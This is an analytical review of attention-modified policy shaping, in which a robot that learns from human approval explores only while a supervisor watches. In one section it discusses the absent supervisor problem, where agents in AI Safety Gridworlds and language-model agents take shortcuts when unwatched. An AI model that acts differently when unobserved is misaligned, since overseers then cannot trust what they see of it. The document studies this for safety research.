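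During the unattended episodes, participants sat behind a curtain and filled in a survey. For each of the 48 squares on the grid, they rated all four pushes, and leaving the cup in place, as good, bad or neutral. Some early participants confused the directions, so the researchers began to state which square the cup would be in before and after each move. The survey answers and the feedback during the experiment both largely followed the oracle's rule that a push towards the goal is good and a push away is bad. This supports using the oracle in place of people in this task. But the researchers had told participants to judge only the direction of the latest push, so they had little reason to judge in any other way.

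Over the twenty laboratory episodes, the average area was −127.4 for AMPS and −180.9 for ordinary policy shaping. With only ten participants, this difference is almost no evidence that one algorithm is better. The p-value is 0.787, so if the two algorithms were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large in nearly four out of five such studies. Results also varied more between participants with AMPS, with a standard deviation of 349 against 141, although AMPS had been steadier in simulation. The researchers attribute the noise to random factors that affect rewards early in learning.

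AMPS had little opportunity to stand out in the laboratory sessions, because its restriction applies only in unattended episodes and only six of the twenty were unattended. Participants gave between 47 and 88 judgements each, enough to cover at most just over a third of the task's 240 combinations of square and action. Both algorithms tended to do better with participants who gave more feedback. The researchers note that AMPS may be especially sensitive to the amount of feedback, because a robot with more approvals can go longer without trying anything new.

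To see how the robot would have performed later, they saved what it had learned with each participant and continued in simulation, without further attention, up to episode 150. They repeated this 100 times per participant. AMPS averaged 11,491 and ordinary policy shaping 10,103, a gain of about 14% (p = 0.085). A gap that large would arise by chance in about one study in twelve, so the result is suggestive but misses the usual standard of one in twenty. The repetitions reduce the effect of chance in the simulated episodes, but they don't make up for the small number of participants.

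The continuation is also partly simulated. The feedback came from real people and a real robot, but the long unattended period, where AMPS should help most, took place on a simulated table where every push moves the cup exactly one square. On the real table, the cup sometimes caught or fell, and researchers put it right. During the unattended episodes, the participant was behind a curtain, but the researchers were still there. When an arm error stopped learning in one of these episodes, they restarted the robot from its last saved episode.

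### Reward, harm and attention

The abstract of the 2018 paper claims that AMPS "performs more safely than policy shaping" when nobody is paying attention. The paper reports reward but not how many cups fell. In the simulation with 20 attended episodes, AMPS was ahead by 2,146 points. That lead could come from 17 fewer falls, or from 21 fewer wasted pushes in each episode with the same number of falls.

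The laboratory totals are just as hard to interpret. Suppose a fall ends an episode, a successful episode earns about 90 points, and an episode with a fall loses about 130. A robot that reached the goal twice and ran out of pushes in the other eighteen episodes would score −180. A robot that reached the goal ten times, dropped the cup eight times and ran out of pushes twice would get the same score. This matches the average for ordinary policy shaping, so that average could come from a robot that broke no cups or from one that broke eight.

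The rule itself is a better reason to expect fewer falls. Since the oracle never approves of a push off the table, an unattended AMPS robot cannot make one from any square where it has an approved push, though it could under ordinary policy shaping. AMPS probably did drop fewer simulated cups when unattended, but a count of falls in the attended and unattended episodes would have shown whether it did, and how often the fallback allowed a fall.

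In both 2018 experiments, the researchers fixed the periods of attention in advance, so the robot did not have to detect them. They describe this as an ideal case that allowed a direct comparison with policy shaping. In their 2019 study, the robot had to detect attention. Participants wore a red jacket, and before each action the robot used an overhead camera to check for red objects in front of its table. The robot could locate the jacket this way, but not determine whether the person wearing it was watching, and it did not check again until the action was over.

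A robot that wrongly concludes that it is alone misses a chance to show its teacher something new. Wrongly concluding that someone is watching is more serious, because the robot goes back to exploring with nobody there to stop it. In the example with four pushes, its chance of making an unapproved push would rise from zero to 50%, nearly as high as under ordinary policy shaping. It would also record those pushes as seen, so it would have less reason to try them again when the teacher was there.

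## What the restriction does for safety and predictability

The approved-action restriction makes an unattended robot more predictable by leaving it fewer actions to choose from. Its effect on safety is harder to establish because it depends on which actions people approved and whether the robot applies the restriction at the right times.

### Uncertainty about the next action

The usual measure of uncertainty about a choice is its entropy. For a robot that takes each action $a$ with probability $\Pr(a)$, the entropy in bits is

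$$H = -\sum_a \Pr(a)\log_2 \Pr(a)$$

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, a choice among four equally likely actions has 2 bits, and a certain choice has none. In the earlier example of four pushes, a robot using ordinary policy shaping pushes the cup east, north, south and west with probabilities of 0.45, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.05. The entropy is about 1.73 bits, close to the 2 bits of choosing at random. AMPS lowers the entropy only to 1.5 bits while the teacher is watching, but to zero once the teacher leaves, because east is the only approved push.

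The difference grows with the length of the route. If five squares in a row had these probabilities, a robot using ordinary policy shaping would make all five approved pushes in about 2% of attempts, while an unattended AMPS robot would make them every time.

Some uncertainty remains where the teacher has approved more than one action. If the teacher has also approved pushing north, and the robot chooses north 88% of the time and east 12%, the entropy of its choice is about 0.53 bits. In a square with one "Bad" and no approvals, AMPS uses its fallback, and the entropy is 1.82 bits, the same as under ordinary policy shaping.

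Ordinary policy shaping also becomes more predictable as the robot learns. If the Q-value of pushing east settles 1 point above those of the other pushes, the entropy is 0.78 bits at the starting temperature of 0.5 and about 0.05 bits after the temperature has fallen for a hundred episodes. The restriction therefore makes the most difference early in learning and in squares where no action yet has a clearly higher Q-value.

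AMPS has a lasting advantage in predictability. Under ordinary policy shaping, the robot keeps updating its Q-values while the teacher is away, so the action it favours may change. Approvals don't change during that time, so in a square with only one approved push, an AMPS robot's behaviour is fixed when the teacher leaves.

Entropy measures only the robot's choice, however. On a real table, even a push that is certain to happen can have an uncertain result.

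### What a person could predict

Someone watching the robot can't see its action probabilities and learns little from seeing it push east once, because a robot using ordinary policy shaping does that 45% of the time. They would need to see it push east from the same square four times in a row to reasonably rule out ordinary policy shaping, which would produce that run about 4% of the time. The robot is also most predictable only when nobody is present to observe it.

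To be useful, a prediction of the robot's behavior therefore has to be made before leaving the house. The teacher has to remember which pushes they approved in up to 48 squares, and someone in the household who never taught the robot has even less information. A map of the approved pushes would probably help both of them more than watching the robot would.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, distinguish predictable movements from legible ones. A movement is predictable if it matches what someone who already knows the robot's goal would expect, and legible if someone who does not know the goal can quickly work it out from the start of the movement. A teacher who approved a route to the far corner of the table should find the unattended robot predictable in this sense. The restriction does not make the robot's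 movements more legible, so a visitor who sees the arm start moving is no better able to tell where the cup is going.

Even clear movements may not help people judge a robot. Wang and colleagues had 60 people each supervise a robot arm through 64 attempts to put a coloured shape into the matching hole. Participants could push the arm onto a better path whenever they thought it necessary. The arm followed prepared paths, though participants believed it was learning from them. It was on course to succeed in 25% of attempts for half the participants and in 75% for the other half. Its movements were predictable, legible or deliberately misleading.

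Legibility had no significant effect on how well people identified the attempts that needed correcting, although with only ten people in each combination of conditions, the study could have missed a modest effect. The robot's competence did affect how people corrected it. When the robot was poor, people did not correct 11.3% of the attempts that were going to fail, compared with 2.8% when it was good. But they interfered with 9.8% of the good robot's attempts that needed no correction, compared with 2.0% of the poor robot's. Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt.

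If people's expectations of a robot depend on what they see it do, a robot using AMPS gives a misleading impression, because many of the new actions it tries under observation will be clumsy. Nobody appears to have tested whether people can predict what such a robot does alone. The survey in the 2018 laboratory study asked participants which pushes were good, and a person could answer correctly without knowing which push the robot would make next.

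### When the robot behaves differently under observation

In the example square, a teacher sees the AMPS robot push east half the time, but alone it pushes east every time. Anyone who expects it to behave the same way unsupervised will therefore be wrong. With good approvals the mistake is harmless, since the robot is more restrained alone than when watched. But some faults might appear only when it is alone. For example, the approved push in one square might lead to a second square, where the only approved push leads back. A watched robot soon breaks out of this loop by trying something new, so the teacher may never notice it. An unattended robot could keep sliding the cup back and forth between the two squares.

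AI safety researchers treat it as a fault when a system behaves differently depending on whether a supervisor is present, and they call this the absent supervisor problem. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, compare it to the diesel cars that ran differently when they detected an emissions test. They built a small test in which a program moves across a grid to a goal worth 50 points, losing 1 point per step. A shortcut crosses a tile where the program loses 30 points, but only in the half of episodes when a supervisor is present, and the program can tell which episodes those are. They score the program by a hidden measure that subtracts the 30 points in every episode. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reports that in an unsupervised episode, the shortcut earns 47 visible points but only 17 on the hidden measure.

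The right behaviour is to take the long way round every time. Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms on this and similar tests. Both learned to collect the visible reward but did badly on the hidden measure, as the researchers expected, because they had no way to handle the problem. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) applies the supervisor test to agents built on language models, and defines safe behaviour as acting consistently whether or not a supervisor is present.

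AMPS fails by that definition. Leike and colleagues suggest penalising a learner in proportion to the mutual information between its actions and the supervisor's presence, which is the amount that knowing one reveals about the other. If a supervisor is present for half of the robot's visits to the example square, AMPS pushes east 75% of the time overall and north and south 12.5% each, an entropy of 1.06 bits. When it is known whether the supervisor was present, the average entropy falls to 0.75 bits. The mutual information is the difference, about 0.31 bits. For ordinary policy shaping it is zero, because that robot chooses actions the same way whether or not a supervisor is present. The penalty would therefore favour ordinary policy shaping, even though it makes an unapproved push 55% of the time when the house is empty.

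This odd result occurs because consistency is only a stand-in for good behaviour. In the gridworld, the program behaves well when supervised, so behaving the same way unsupervised means behaving well there too. An AMPS robot behaves differently in the two cases because it takes its risks while the supervisor is present and acts cautiously when the supervisor is absent. The causes also differ. A gridworld program takes the shortcut because the punishment disappears with the supervisor. An AMPS robot gets the same task reward in both cases, and human feedback never enters its Q-values, so it gains nothing from being unsupervised.

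That answers the objection that AMPS rewards concealment, but the teacher still cannot directly check what the robot does alone. Leike and colleagues also propose random inspections, so that a program always has reason to act as if it were being watched. An AMPS robot does not need that incentive, but inspections could give the teacher evidence of its behavior. The inspections would have to use recordings from a camera that the robot does not count as attention, because a visible inspector would make it start exploring again.

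*PARENTING* (Frye and Feige, 2019) offers some evidence that a program can carry supervised behaviour into unsupervised periods. The program learns from the preferences of a "parent" and gets no signal about actions the parent did not see. Frye and Feige trained it on the absent-supervisor grid, using 50 questions to the parent. During training, the supervisor was always present and the shortcut carried a smaller penalty of 10 points. They then took the supervisor away. In 100 trials, the program never took the shortcut. It kept to the best route in 96 and ran into a wall in the other four.

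Frye and Feige explain that if feedback on unsupervised actions is left out, the problem becomes how to cope with changed surroundings. The red bars that marked the supervisor's presence were part of what the program saw, so removing them could disturb its decisions. AMPS avoids this in the cup task because the robot looks up approvals by the cup's square, which stays the same when the teacher leaves the room. The trials used a programmed parent whose feedback was always right, so they did not test how well the approach handles human error.

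### When nothing is approved

The restriction can prevent an accident only if the current state has an approved action and the approval is sound. The robot must also correctly judge whether a supervisor is present, and its representation of the state must include anything that could make the action dangerous. If any of these conditions fails, the robot may break a cup.

Even a few gaps in the approvals can make a robot likely to need its fallback, because it takes many steps. Suppose 90% of the states it visits have an approved action and the gaps fall at random. The chance of getting through 20 steps without using the fallback is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. To raise that chance to 90%, people would have to approve actions for about 99.5% of the states the robot visits. In practice, gaps probably cluster, so a robot may never meet one on a well-taught route but may meet several in a row once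 it strays.

On a table with four open sides, 28 of the 192 possible pushes drop the cup. We can roughly estimate the risk by assuming that the cup is equally likely to be in any square at each step, that gaps are spread evenly, that approved pushes are always safe, and that the fallback picks a push at random. With 90% coverage, about a quarter of 20-step runs would include a fall, compared with about 96% if the robot picked every push at random. The restriction would therefore prevent most accidents, but few households would accept the remaining rate.

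A real fallback should do better than random once the robot has learned from some falls, but it is still a form of Boltzmann exploration, which Leike and colleagues point out does not guarantee safety.

The robot could stop instead. This would be safe in the cup task, since a cup left on a table stays there. But with 90% coverage, the robot would complete a five-push route only 59% of the time, and on a long task it would stop after nine steps on average. Stopping can also be dangerous, for instance if the robot is holding a pan over a lit stove or blocking a doorway. Leike and colleagues raise a similar problem with measuring a robot's side effects against what would have happened if it had done nothing, which is a poor standard when doing nothing would have a bad outcome.

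Stopping works better when the robot waits for a person, and Frye and Feige measured how much harm this can prevent. In another gridworld, their program had to reach a goal on an island without falling into the water. Before each step, it counted the number of times $f$ it had already asked for guidance in the same immediate surroundings. It then paused with probability $p^f$, where $p$ sets how cautious it is. When it paused, it proposed two actions, and the parent could choose one, accept either or reject both. With $p$ at 0.99, the program still paused about 90% of the time after ten requests in the same place. With $p$ at 0.5, the chance fell to 12.5% after three requests.

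The table gives averages over 1,000 trials for each method, up to the point where the program had learned the best policy.

| Method | Falls into the water | Requests for guidance | Comparisons of recorded actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 2,300 | None | None |
| Learning from comparisons only | 47 | None | 51 |
| Pausing, with $p = 0.5$ | 15 | 25 | 6 |
| Pausing, with $p = 0.99$ | 0.6 | 49 | 0 |

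The most cautious program asked its parent roughly as many questions as the one that only compared recordings, but it fell in about 1% as often. It was safer because it asked before acting instead of afterward, as AMPS does.

The human supervisor, or "parent", in Frye and Feige's work was always available, but an unattended robot might have to wait until evening for an answer. A designer could have the robot call for attention, as Kessler Faulkner and colleagues did in 2019, or fall back on a trusted baseline policy. Sarraf and Short (2024), in *Information Transfer of Actions in Unexplored States using Policy Shaping*, try to fill gaps in human approval by looking for similar actions that people have already approved elsewhere.

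### When an approval is wrong

Suppose every state has an approved action, but each approval rests on a single "Good", the least that AMPS requires, and has a 90% chance of being correct. If the errors are independent, the chance that 20 such approvals are all correct is again about 12%.

If the policy-shaping formula were correct, requiring a feedback balance of two would make approvals much more reliable. Each would be right with a probability of about 98.8%, and there would be a 78% chance that all 20 were right. A balance of three would raise that chance to 97%. But the teacher would have to give two or three times as much feedback to cover the same states, so with the same amount of feedback, fewer states would be covered. The gain disappears if one person makes the same mistake each time, which Cederborg and colleagues thought likely.

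A mistaken approval does more damage under AMPS than under ordinary policy shaping. Suppose somebody presses "Good" by accident as the cup goes over the edge, and nobody has approved any other push from that square. A robot using ordinary policy shaping is extremely unlikely to repeat that push after one fall. An unattended AMPS robot will push every later cup that reaches the square onto the floor, because that push is its only approved action there and a low Q-value cannot remove it from the approved actions. The robot can't stop until somebody watches it again and presses "Bad".

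*Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback* (2020) proposes a way for a robot to catch such mistakes by itself. Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, who had earlier developed AMPS, call the method Revision Estimation from Partially Incorrect Resources, or REPaIR. It checks feedback against the total reward of the episodes in which it occurred, because a good action early in an episode may not produce a reward until the end.

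For each combination of state, action and feedback, the robot stores the highest total reward from any episode that included it. It then scales these stored values so that the lowest so far is 0 and the highest is 1. The scaled value is the robot's trust in "Good" feedback, and 1 minus that value is its trust in "Bad" feedback. The robot keeps feedback if its trust is above an upper threshold, reverses it if its trust is below a lower one, and ignores it in between. For policy shaping in the simulation, the thresholds were 0.35 and 0.05.

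In the cup task, the recorded totals might run from −130 to 96. If the best total for a push that always drops the cup were −127, the trust in a "Good" for that push would be 3/226, or about 0.01, and REPaIR would change the "Good" to a "Bad". REPaIR could do this only after the robot had dropped a cup at least once.

The researchers tested REPaIR on a simulated task in which a robot had to put four objects in one bin and two in another. They varied the share of states with correct feedback from none to all, and compared policy shaping with REPaIR against plain policy shaping at ten settings of $C$, the assumed accuracy of the feedback. When feedback was correct in 40% of states, REPaIR did significantly better than all ten settings. When it was always correct, REPaIR did better than six and worse than three. Some of the settings were far from the teacher's actual accuracy, so they were fairly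 easy to beat. The results suggest that REPaIR is useful mainly when nobody knows how reliable the feedback will be.

A trial on a real robot was too small to add much. The robot had to find and grasp a cup, with feedback from a camera that could not see the cup in a quarter of the gripper's positions and saw only part of it in another eighth. Over five runs per method, policy shaping with REPaIR averaged an area of 1,788, compared with 1,680 for policy shaping that treated the camera's feedback as reliable and 1,027 for policy shaping that treated it as largely unreliable. The differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.44).

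Kessler Faulkner and colleagues designed REPaIR for errors that depend on the state. For example, a person who does not understand how far an arm can bend may give good advice in the middle of the table and dangerous advice at its edges. Assuming such errors is more realistic than assuming random slips, but REPaIR needs a correct reward function. If a teacher presses "Bad" because the arm passed too close to somebody's face, and the reward covers only the cup, one very successful episode could lead REPaIR to reverse the warning. They did not test REPaIR with AMPS, where the reversal might be worse because it could add a rejected action to the approved list.

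### How good human judgement is

Recent evidence suggests that human help is often much less than 90% accurate, at least when people take the controls. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated arm on three handling tasks. All eight were familiar with operating robots remotely, and they could take over with a hand controller whenever they thought the robot was failing. The researchers then compared each human action with the best action according to a separately trained policy.

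After a human's correcting action, the robot needed on average 3.16 times as many steps to finish as it would have after the best action, compared with 1.91 times for demonstrations, in which people performed the whole task. In 30.1% of the interventions, the robot ended up further from finishing. The human's action was better than the robot's own in only 52% to 70% of corrections.

These figures are not direct estimates of how often a "Good" would be wrong, because steering an arm through a controller is harder than recognising a sensible push. Participants in the 2018 cup study largely agreed with the oracle about which pushes were good. Teegavarapu and colleagues also measured speed, so a careful detour around something fragile would have counted as a poor correction. But their results make it hard to assume that a supervisor's input is nearly always right on a more complicated task.

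They also found that people judge longer stretches of behaviour than AMPS assumes. Participants tended to step in when the robot had made little progress for a while, even if its latest action was no worse than usual. A "Bad" given for that reason would count against the last action, although the fault lay in the whole sequence. The cup study reduced this risk by having people judge the direction of each push separately, but that would be tedious in a kitchen. Stalled progress only partly explains the interventions. A model that used it to predict them caught about 61%, but people had stepped in at only 17.5% of the moments it flagged.

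Teegavarapu and colleagues concluded that a robot should treat corrections as hints about where to explore. Their algorithm gives a small bonus to actions people took when they intervened, and estimates the task's reward separately so that the bonus cannot distort that estimate. In simulation, methods that copied human corrections were competitive when the corrections came from a policy that always succeeded, but the new algorithm did best when the corrections were worse. AMPS is stricter, since an approval can leave the unattended robot with no choice of action. However, Teegavarapu and colleagues measured success at the task, and a strict rule may still be right where a new action could break something.

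People's standards may also shift during training. Wang and colleagues found that people were more lenient with a clumsy robot, so some early approvals may be for actions the same people would later reject. AMPS keeps those approvals at full strength until enough criticism cancels them.

AMPS never counts silence as approval, so it avoids one source of error in methods that treat the absence of a correction as endorsement. In Wang and colleagues' study, the poorly performing robot was heading for failure in 48 of its 64 attempts. If people missed 11.3% of those failures and left 98% of the 16 sound attempts alone, about a quarter of the attempts they left alone were failures. The paper reports 4% for that share, which is hard to reconcile with its other figures.

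### When the robot is wrong about being watched

The robot's more serious error in detecting attention is to conclude that a supervisor is present when the room is empty. In the example square, the chance of an unapproved push is half the rate of these false detections. If that rate is 5%, the chance is 2.5% per step, or about 40% for at least one unapproved push in 20 steps if the errors are independent. They may well not be, because a single cause can persist across steps. The robot in the 2019 study looked for a red jacket, so one left on a chair would have misled it for as long as it stayed there.

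False detections matter more in a house where people rarely watch the robot. Suppose somebody is watching 5% of the time, and the detector picks them up in 90% of those moments, with the same 5% rate of false detections. Out of 1,000 moments, the robot would correctly detect an observer in 45 and wrongly detect one in about 48. It would therefore be alone in more than half of the moments when it detected an observer. A designer should accept many missed observers in exchange for fewer false detections, or require a deliberate signal, such as a button that the person holds down while watching.

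Detecting a person, or even their gaze, also does not establish that they are paying attention. In *Attune*, Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026) tracked the eyes of 12 people as each watched eight minutes of recorded video of two robots, with three camera views of each robot. People concentrated on a few of the six views and differed in which ones. They looked at a robot more when it was making precise arm and gripper movements than when it was driving or standing still. Some participants realised afterwards that they had stopped paying attention when a scene became predictable. When they could not tell what a robot was trying to do, their gaze became passive.

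Zhou and colleagues note that eye tracking alone cannot show why someone's gaze moved. Their participants had no training as robot operators, and the researchers asked them to talk to the robots as they watched, which may have changed where they looked. The study is better evidence that attention varies than of how it would vary in a kitchen. Still, it points to a difficulty for AMPS, because the restriction makes the robot repetitive and people may stop paying attention to a repetitive robot. Even in an attended session, the teacher's mind could wander during a familiar stretch, just before the robot tries something new.

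Even an attentive person may fail to prevent an accident. Wang and colleagues' participants had little to do but supervise and expected extra pay for each success, yet they let through 11.3% of the poorly performing robot's failures. Teegavarapu and colleagues observed people waiting for progress to stall before stepping in, which would be too late for a cup that is one push from the edge. AMPS moves exploration into the hours when somebody could intervene, and how much harm that prevents depends on how often they intervene in time.

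### What the robot's state leaves out

In the cup task, a person who presses "Good" considers the whole room, but the robot links the judgement only to the cup's square. Suppose a parent approves pushing a cup of coffee towards the edge of the table while the kitchen is empty. The next day, a toddler is standing at that edge. The robot finds the cup in the same square, looks up the approval and makes the same push. The algorithm has worked correctly, and the approval was right when the parent gave it.

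Leike and colleagues give a similar list of things a robot should avoid while moving a box, including breaking a vase, scratching the furniture and bumping into people. They argue that specifying every such constraint takes a lot of work and still misses some. Human approval seems to avoid this problem, since people apply these constraints without having to state them, but only if the robot can recognise when the circumstances in which an action was approved have changed.

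A small change in the surroundings can make an approved action unsafe. In another of Leike and colleagues' tests, a program learns to cross a lake of lava by a bridge. The researchers then move the bridge by one square, so a memorised route leads into the lava. Similarly, if somebody moved the kitchen table by one square and the robot still measured positions from its own base, an approved push could send the cup over the edge.

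The obvious remedy is to add information to the state, but each addition multiplies the number of approvals people have to give. Recording whether a child is nearby, whether the cup is full and whether it is made of glass would raise the cup task's 240 combinations of square and action to 1,920. No participant in the 2018 study judged even half of the original 240, so most of the new combinations would have no approval, and the robot would use its fallback far more often.

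The choice of what to add to the state description also matters. A designer who wanted the robot to take account of people might record whether anyone is standing at the table. Supervisors usually stand at the table, so the robot would store nearly all of its approvals under states with a person present. When the supervisor left, the robot would be in states where nobody had approved any action.

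## How the restriction can hold a robot in a poor policy

Even if every approval is sound, a restricted robot may keep doing its job badly. Suppose a cup starts five pushes from the goal, and a person watches the robot take nine pushes to move it there. The cup arrives safely, so the person approves each push. The robot earns 92 points for this route but would earn 96 for the shortest one. If nobody approves anything else, the robot will take the nine-push route with every cup it moves alone.

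The policy-shaping formula makes this certain. An unattended AMPS robot divides the weight of each approved action by the total weight of all approved actions in the state. With only one approved action, the two are the same:

$$\Pr(a) = \frac{\Pr_Q(a)\,\Pr_{\text{right}}(a)}{\Pr_Q(a)\,\Pr_{\text{right}}(a)} = 1$$

The Q-value cancels out, so it cannot change the choice, however low it is. While the robot is alone, it collects no evidence about other pushes from these squares, and it could not act on such evidence if it had any.

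### Two approved pushes that undo each other

The nine-push route does reach the goal. A robot caught in the back-and-forth loop described earlier never reaches it, because one square's only approved push is east and the next square's is west. The robot loses a point with each push. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues limited their laboratory episodes to twenty pushes, so a robot caught in this loop from the start of one of those episodes would score −20. Without a limit, it would continue until somebody came home, making 2,880 pushes in eight hours at one push every ten seconds.

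If all the Q-values start at zero, those of the two approved pushes in the loop fall towards −1, while those of the untried pushes stay at zero. At that point, a robot using ordinary policy shaping would make the looping push only about 8% of the time and would soon leave the loop, but the AMPS robot still makes it every time.

A designer who looks only at the Q-values can also miss the problem and think that the robot is doing well. Suppose the robot learned in an earlier session that pushing north from the second square is worth 60 points, but nobody pressed "Good" for it. Q-learning values the push into that square at −1 + 0.9 × 60 = 53, because it assumes that the robot will take the best action next, whether or not the restriction allows it. Singh and colleagues, writing on the convergence of learning algorithms, call such methods off-policy, meaning that they may update their estimates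 using actions the learner does not take.

The oracle in the 2018 simulation could not have created this loop, because only one of the two pushes between neighbouring squares leads towards the goal. People could create it, since some of the 2018 participants confused the directions and many of Ho and colleagues' dog trainers praised steps away from the house. One misplaced "Good" is enough to create the loop if the square has no other approved push.

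If the robot had a second approved push that led somewhere else, it could choose between the two and would usually leave the loop within a few moves. On a real table, the loop might also end by chance if the cup slipped sideways into another square. If the robot knows where each push leads, the designer can have it trace its approved pushes from the starting square before the teacher leaves and report any chain that returns to an earlier square without reaching the goal.

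### How long a better action has to wait

A robot that is supervised only some of the time can still discover better actions, but slowly. Suppose a square has one approved push and three that the teacher has not seen, all with equal Q-values. The robot visits the square once per episode, and someone watches one episode in five.

During an attended visit, AMPS picks an unseen push half the time, so a new push takes two attended visits on average. A particular push is equally likely to be the first, second or third that the robot tries, which makes the average wait four attended visits, or 20 episodes. With $m$ unseen actions and a share $f$ of episodes attended, the average number of episodes before the robot first tries a given one is

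$$T = \frac{m+1}{f}$$

Trying all three takes 30 episodes on average, but some waits are much longer. After 20 episodes, four of them attended, the chance that the robot has not tried the push in question is still 35%. If the robot could choose among 20 unseen actions, as it might with a more flexible arm, the average wait for a particular one would be 105 episodes.

Squares away from the usual route do worse because the robot seldom visits them. If it reaches a square only once in ten episodes, the average wait for one of three unseen pushes is 200 episodes. Twenty attended episodes would include about two visits to that square, which give the robot a one in three chance of trying a given push. If the supervisor then leaves for good, the robot will never try the remaining pushes, because the square already has an approved one.

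Trying a better action once may not be enough either. Suppose the approved push has a Q-value of 40 when the robot first tries a better push, whose true value is 50. With a learning rate of 0.1, that try moves the better push's Q-value a tenth of the way from 0 to 50, so it reaches only 5. At a temperature of 0.5, the 35-point gap makes the robot practically certain to choose the old push whenever it compares the two. This holds even if the teacher pressed "Good" for the new push, since more approval can at most double its weight. And because the teacher has now seen the new push, the robot no longer prioritizes it as new.

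Ordinary policy shaping has the same weakness. A designer could reduce it by setting all Q-values high at the start, so that the robot rates every action highly until experience lowers the estimate. The robot would then try a newly approved push several times, even if the first attempts went badly. But it would also be more likely to try every other action in squares where it uses the fallback, including pushes off the edge.

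### Why the convergence proof requires endless exploration

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved the convergence guarantee mentioned earlier for a robot that stores a separate value for each combination of state and action. The guarantee requires the robot to keep trying each action endlessly, because each try removes only part of the error. If the learning rate is 0.1 and the target value stays fixed, 90% of the initial error remains after one try and 35% after ten. An action the robot never tries keeps its starting value, even if that value is wrong.

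Where results vary from one try to the next, the learning rates also have to shrink at the right speed. For each combination of state and action, the rates $\alpha_1, \alpha_2, \dots$ used on successive tries must satisfy

$$\sum_n \alpha_n = \infty \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_n \alpha_n^2 < \infty$$

The first condition lets the robot correct an initial error of any size. The second makes later corrections small enough for good and bad luck to average out. The computer scientist Mark Humphrys works through the example $\alpha_n = 1/n^p$, which meets both conditions if $p$ is above ½ and no greater than 1. If $p = 1$ and the target stays fixed, the estimate is a plain average of the results. If the robot stops trying an action after a few attempts, its estimate for that action will always retain some of the starting guess or of the luck in those attempts.

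Such an error also spreads. The Q-value of a push depends on the highest Q-value in the next square, so if the robot undervalues the best push there, it undervalues every push that leads there. The robot therefore undervalues pushes toward an untried shortcut even from several squares away.

In the 2018 work, exploration also ends because the temperature falls by 1% in each episode under both algorithms. If a robot makes one choice between two actions in each episode, and one Q-value stays 1 point below the other, it will take the lower-valued action fewer than five times on average, however many episodes follow. Ordinary policy shaping with this schedule therefore also fails to meet the requirement to keep trying actions endlessly. It stops exploring gradually, while AMPS stops as soon as the supervisor leaves a square with an approved push.

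In principle, a robot could do all its exploring under supervision and still learn the correct Q-values. Humphrys notes that Q-learning may visit states and actions in any order, as long as it visits each of them infinitely often. Singh and colleagues similarly note that off-policy methods can, at least conceptually, separate exploration from control. The convergence proof therefore still holds if the robot behaves cautiously when alone, provided that supervised exploration never ends and reaches every state. Few households will supervise a robot that much. Even with perfect Q-values, the robot would take the nine-push route when alone, because learning the correct values does not add actions to the approved list.

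### Stopping too early

Since the 1970s, economists have studied learners that settle on the wrong choice. Michael Rothschild's *A Two-Armed Bandit Theory of Market Pricing* (1974) considers a shop that can charge one of two prices and does not know how many customers will buy at each. This is a bandit problem, in which a learner chooses repeatedly among options with unknown average payoffs. Rothschild showed that a shop that makes the best use of its information will eventually settle on one price, with some chance that it is the less profitable one. This outcome is called incomplete learning.

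The shop's mistake is reasonable. Each experiment costs money now, the benefit comes later, and at some point the shop has enough evidence that another experiment isn't worth its cost. AMPS doesn't compare what the robot could gain by exploring with what it could lose. When no supervisor is present, a robot with only one approved push stops exploring, whether the possible improvement is 4 points or 400, and whether the untried push leads towards the middle of the table or over the edge.

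The learner's own results may also push it towards stopping. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. They look at how learning could explain resistance to change in people and organisations, which is commonly attributed to a dislike of risk. Denrell, in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, describes the mechanism. A learner that returns to options it rates highly and avoids those it rates poorly will discover if it has overrated an option, but never that it has underrated one it avoids.

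For example, suppose that a familiar action always earns 0, while a new one earns +3 or −1 with equal probability, an average of +1. A learner that stops trying any action whose average result so far is negative has a 50% chance of getting −1 on its first try and abandoning the new action. Its estimate then stays at −1, even though the new action is better on average. Learners whose first result was +3 keep trying the action and get a more accurate estimate. Averaged over many learners, the estimate for the new action is too low, even though none of them is risk-averse.

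Unlike this learner, an unattended AMPS robot repeats actions according to the teacher's approval rather than its own estimates. In a square with one approved push, it corrects both overestimates and underestimates of that push, but no errors about the other pushes. The hot stove effect still appears in the teacher's judgements, where mistaken criticism lasts much longer than mistaken praise. In the earlier example of four pushes, once the teacher has watched them all, the robot makes the approved push on 72.5% of attended visits, so the teacher has plenty of chances to withdraw mistaken praise. It makes the criticised push on only 2.5% of them. If the robot visits the square once an episode and somebody watches one episode in five, the teacher sees that push again about once in 200 episodes.

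Denrell extends the theory to learners that choose a poorly rated option less often but don't drop it entirely, and finds that the bias remains. A robot using ordinary policy shaping learns this way. It can return to an action that somebody criticised, but does so too rarely to gather equally good evidence about that action and the alternatives.

### Safe regions that do not connect

Methods that define the permitted set with mathematical guarantees instead of approval can also get stuck. In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that looks for the best settings, for example of a robot's controls, without ever trying one whose result would fall below a safety threshold. Like the rover method described earlier, it works outward from a safe starting point and relies on a known limit on how fast results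 can change.

If $\ell(x)$ is a cautious lower estimate of the result at setting $x$, $L$ is the limit on the rate of change, and $h$ is the threshold, then SafeOpt accepts a new setting $x'$ as safe when

$$\ell(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h$$

for some setting $x$ that it has already accepted, where $d$ is the distance between the two. With a threshold of 0, a limit of 2 points per unit of distance and a lower estimate of 3, every setting within 1.5 units is safe. Testing those settings improves the estimates and may add others further out. At each step, SafeOpt tests the setting it is least certain about, choosing from those that might be the best and those that might enlarge the safe set.

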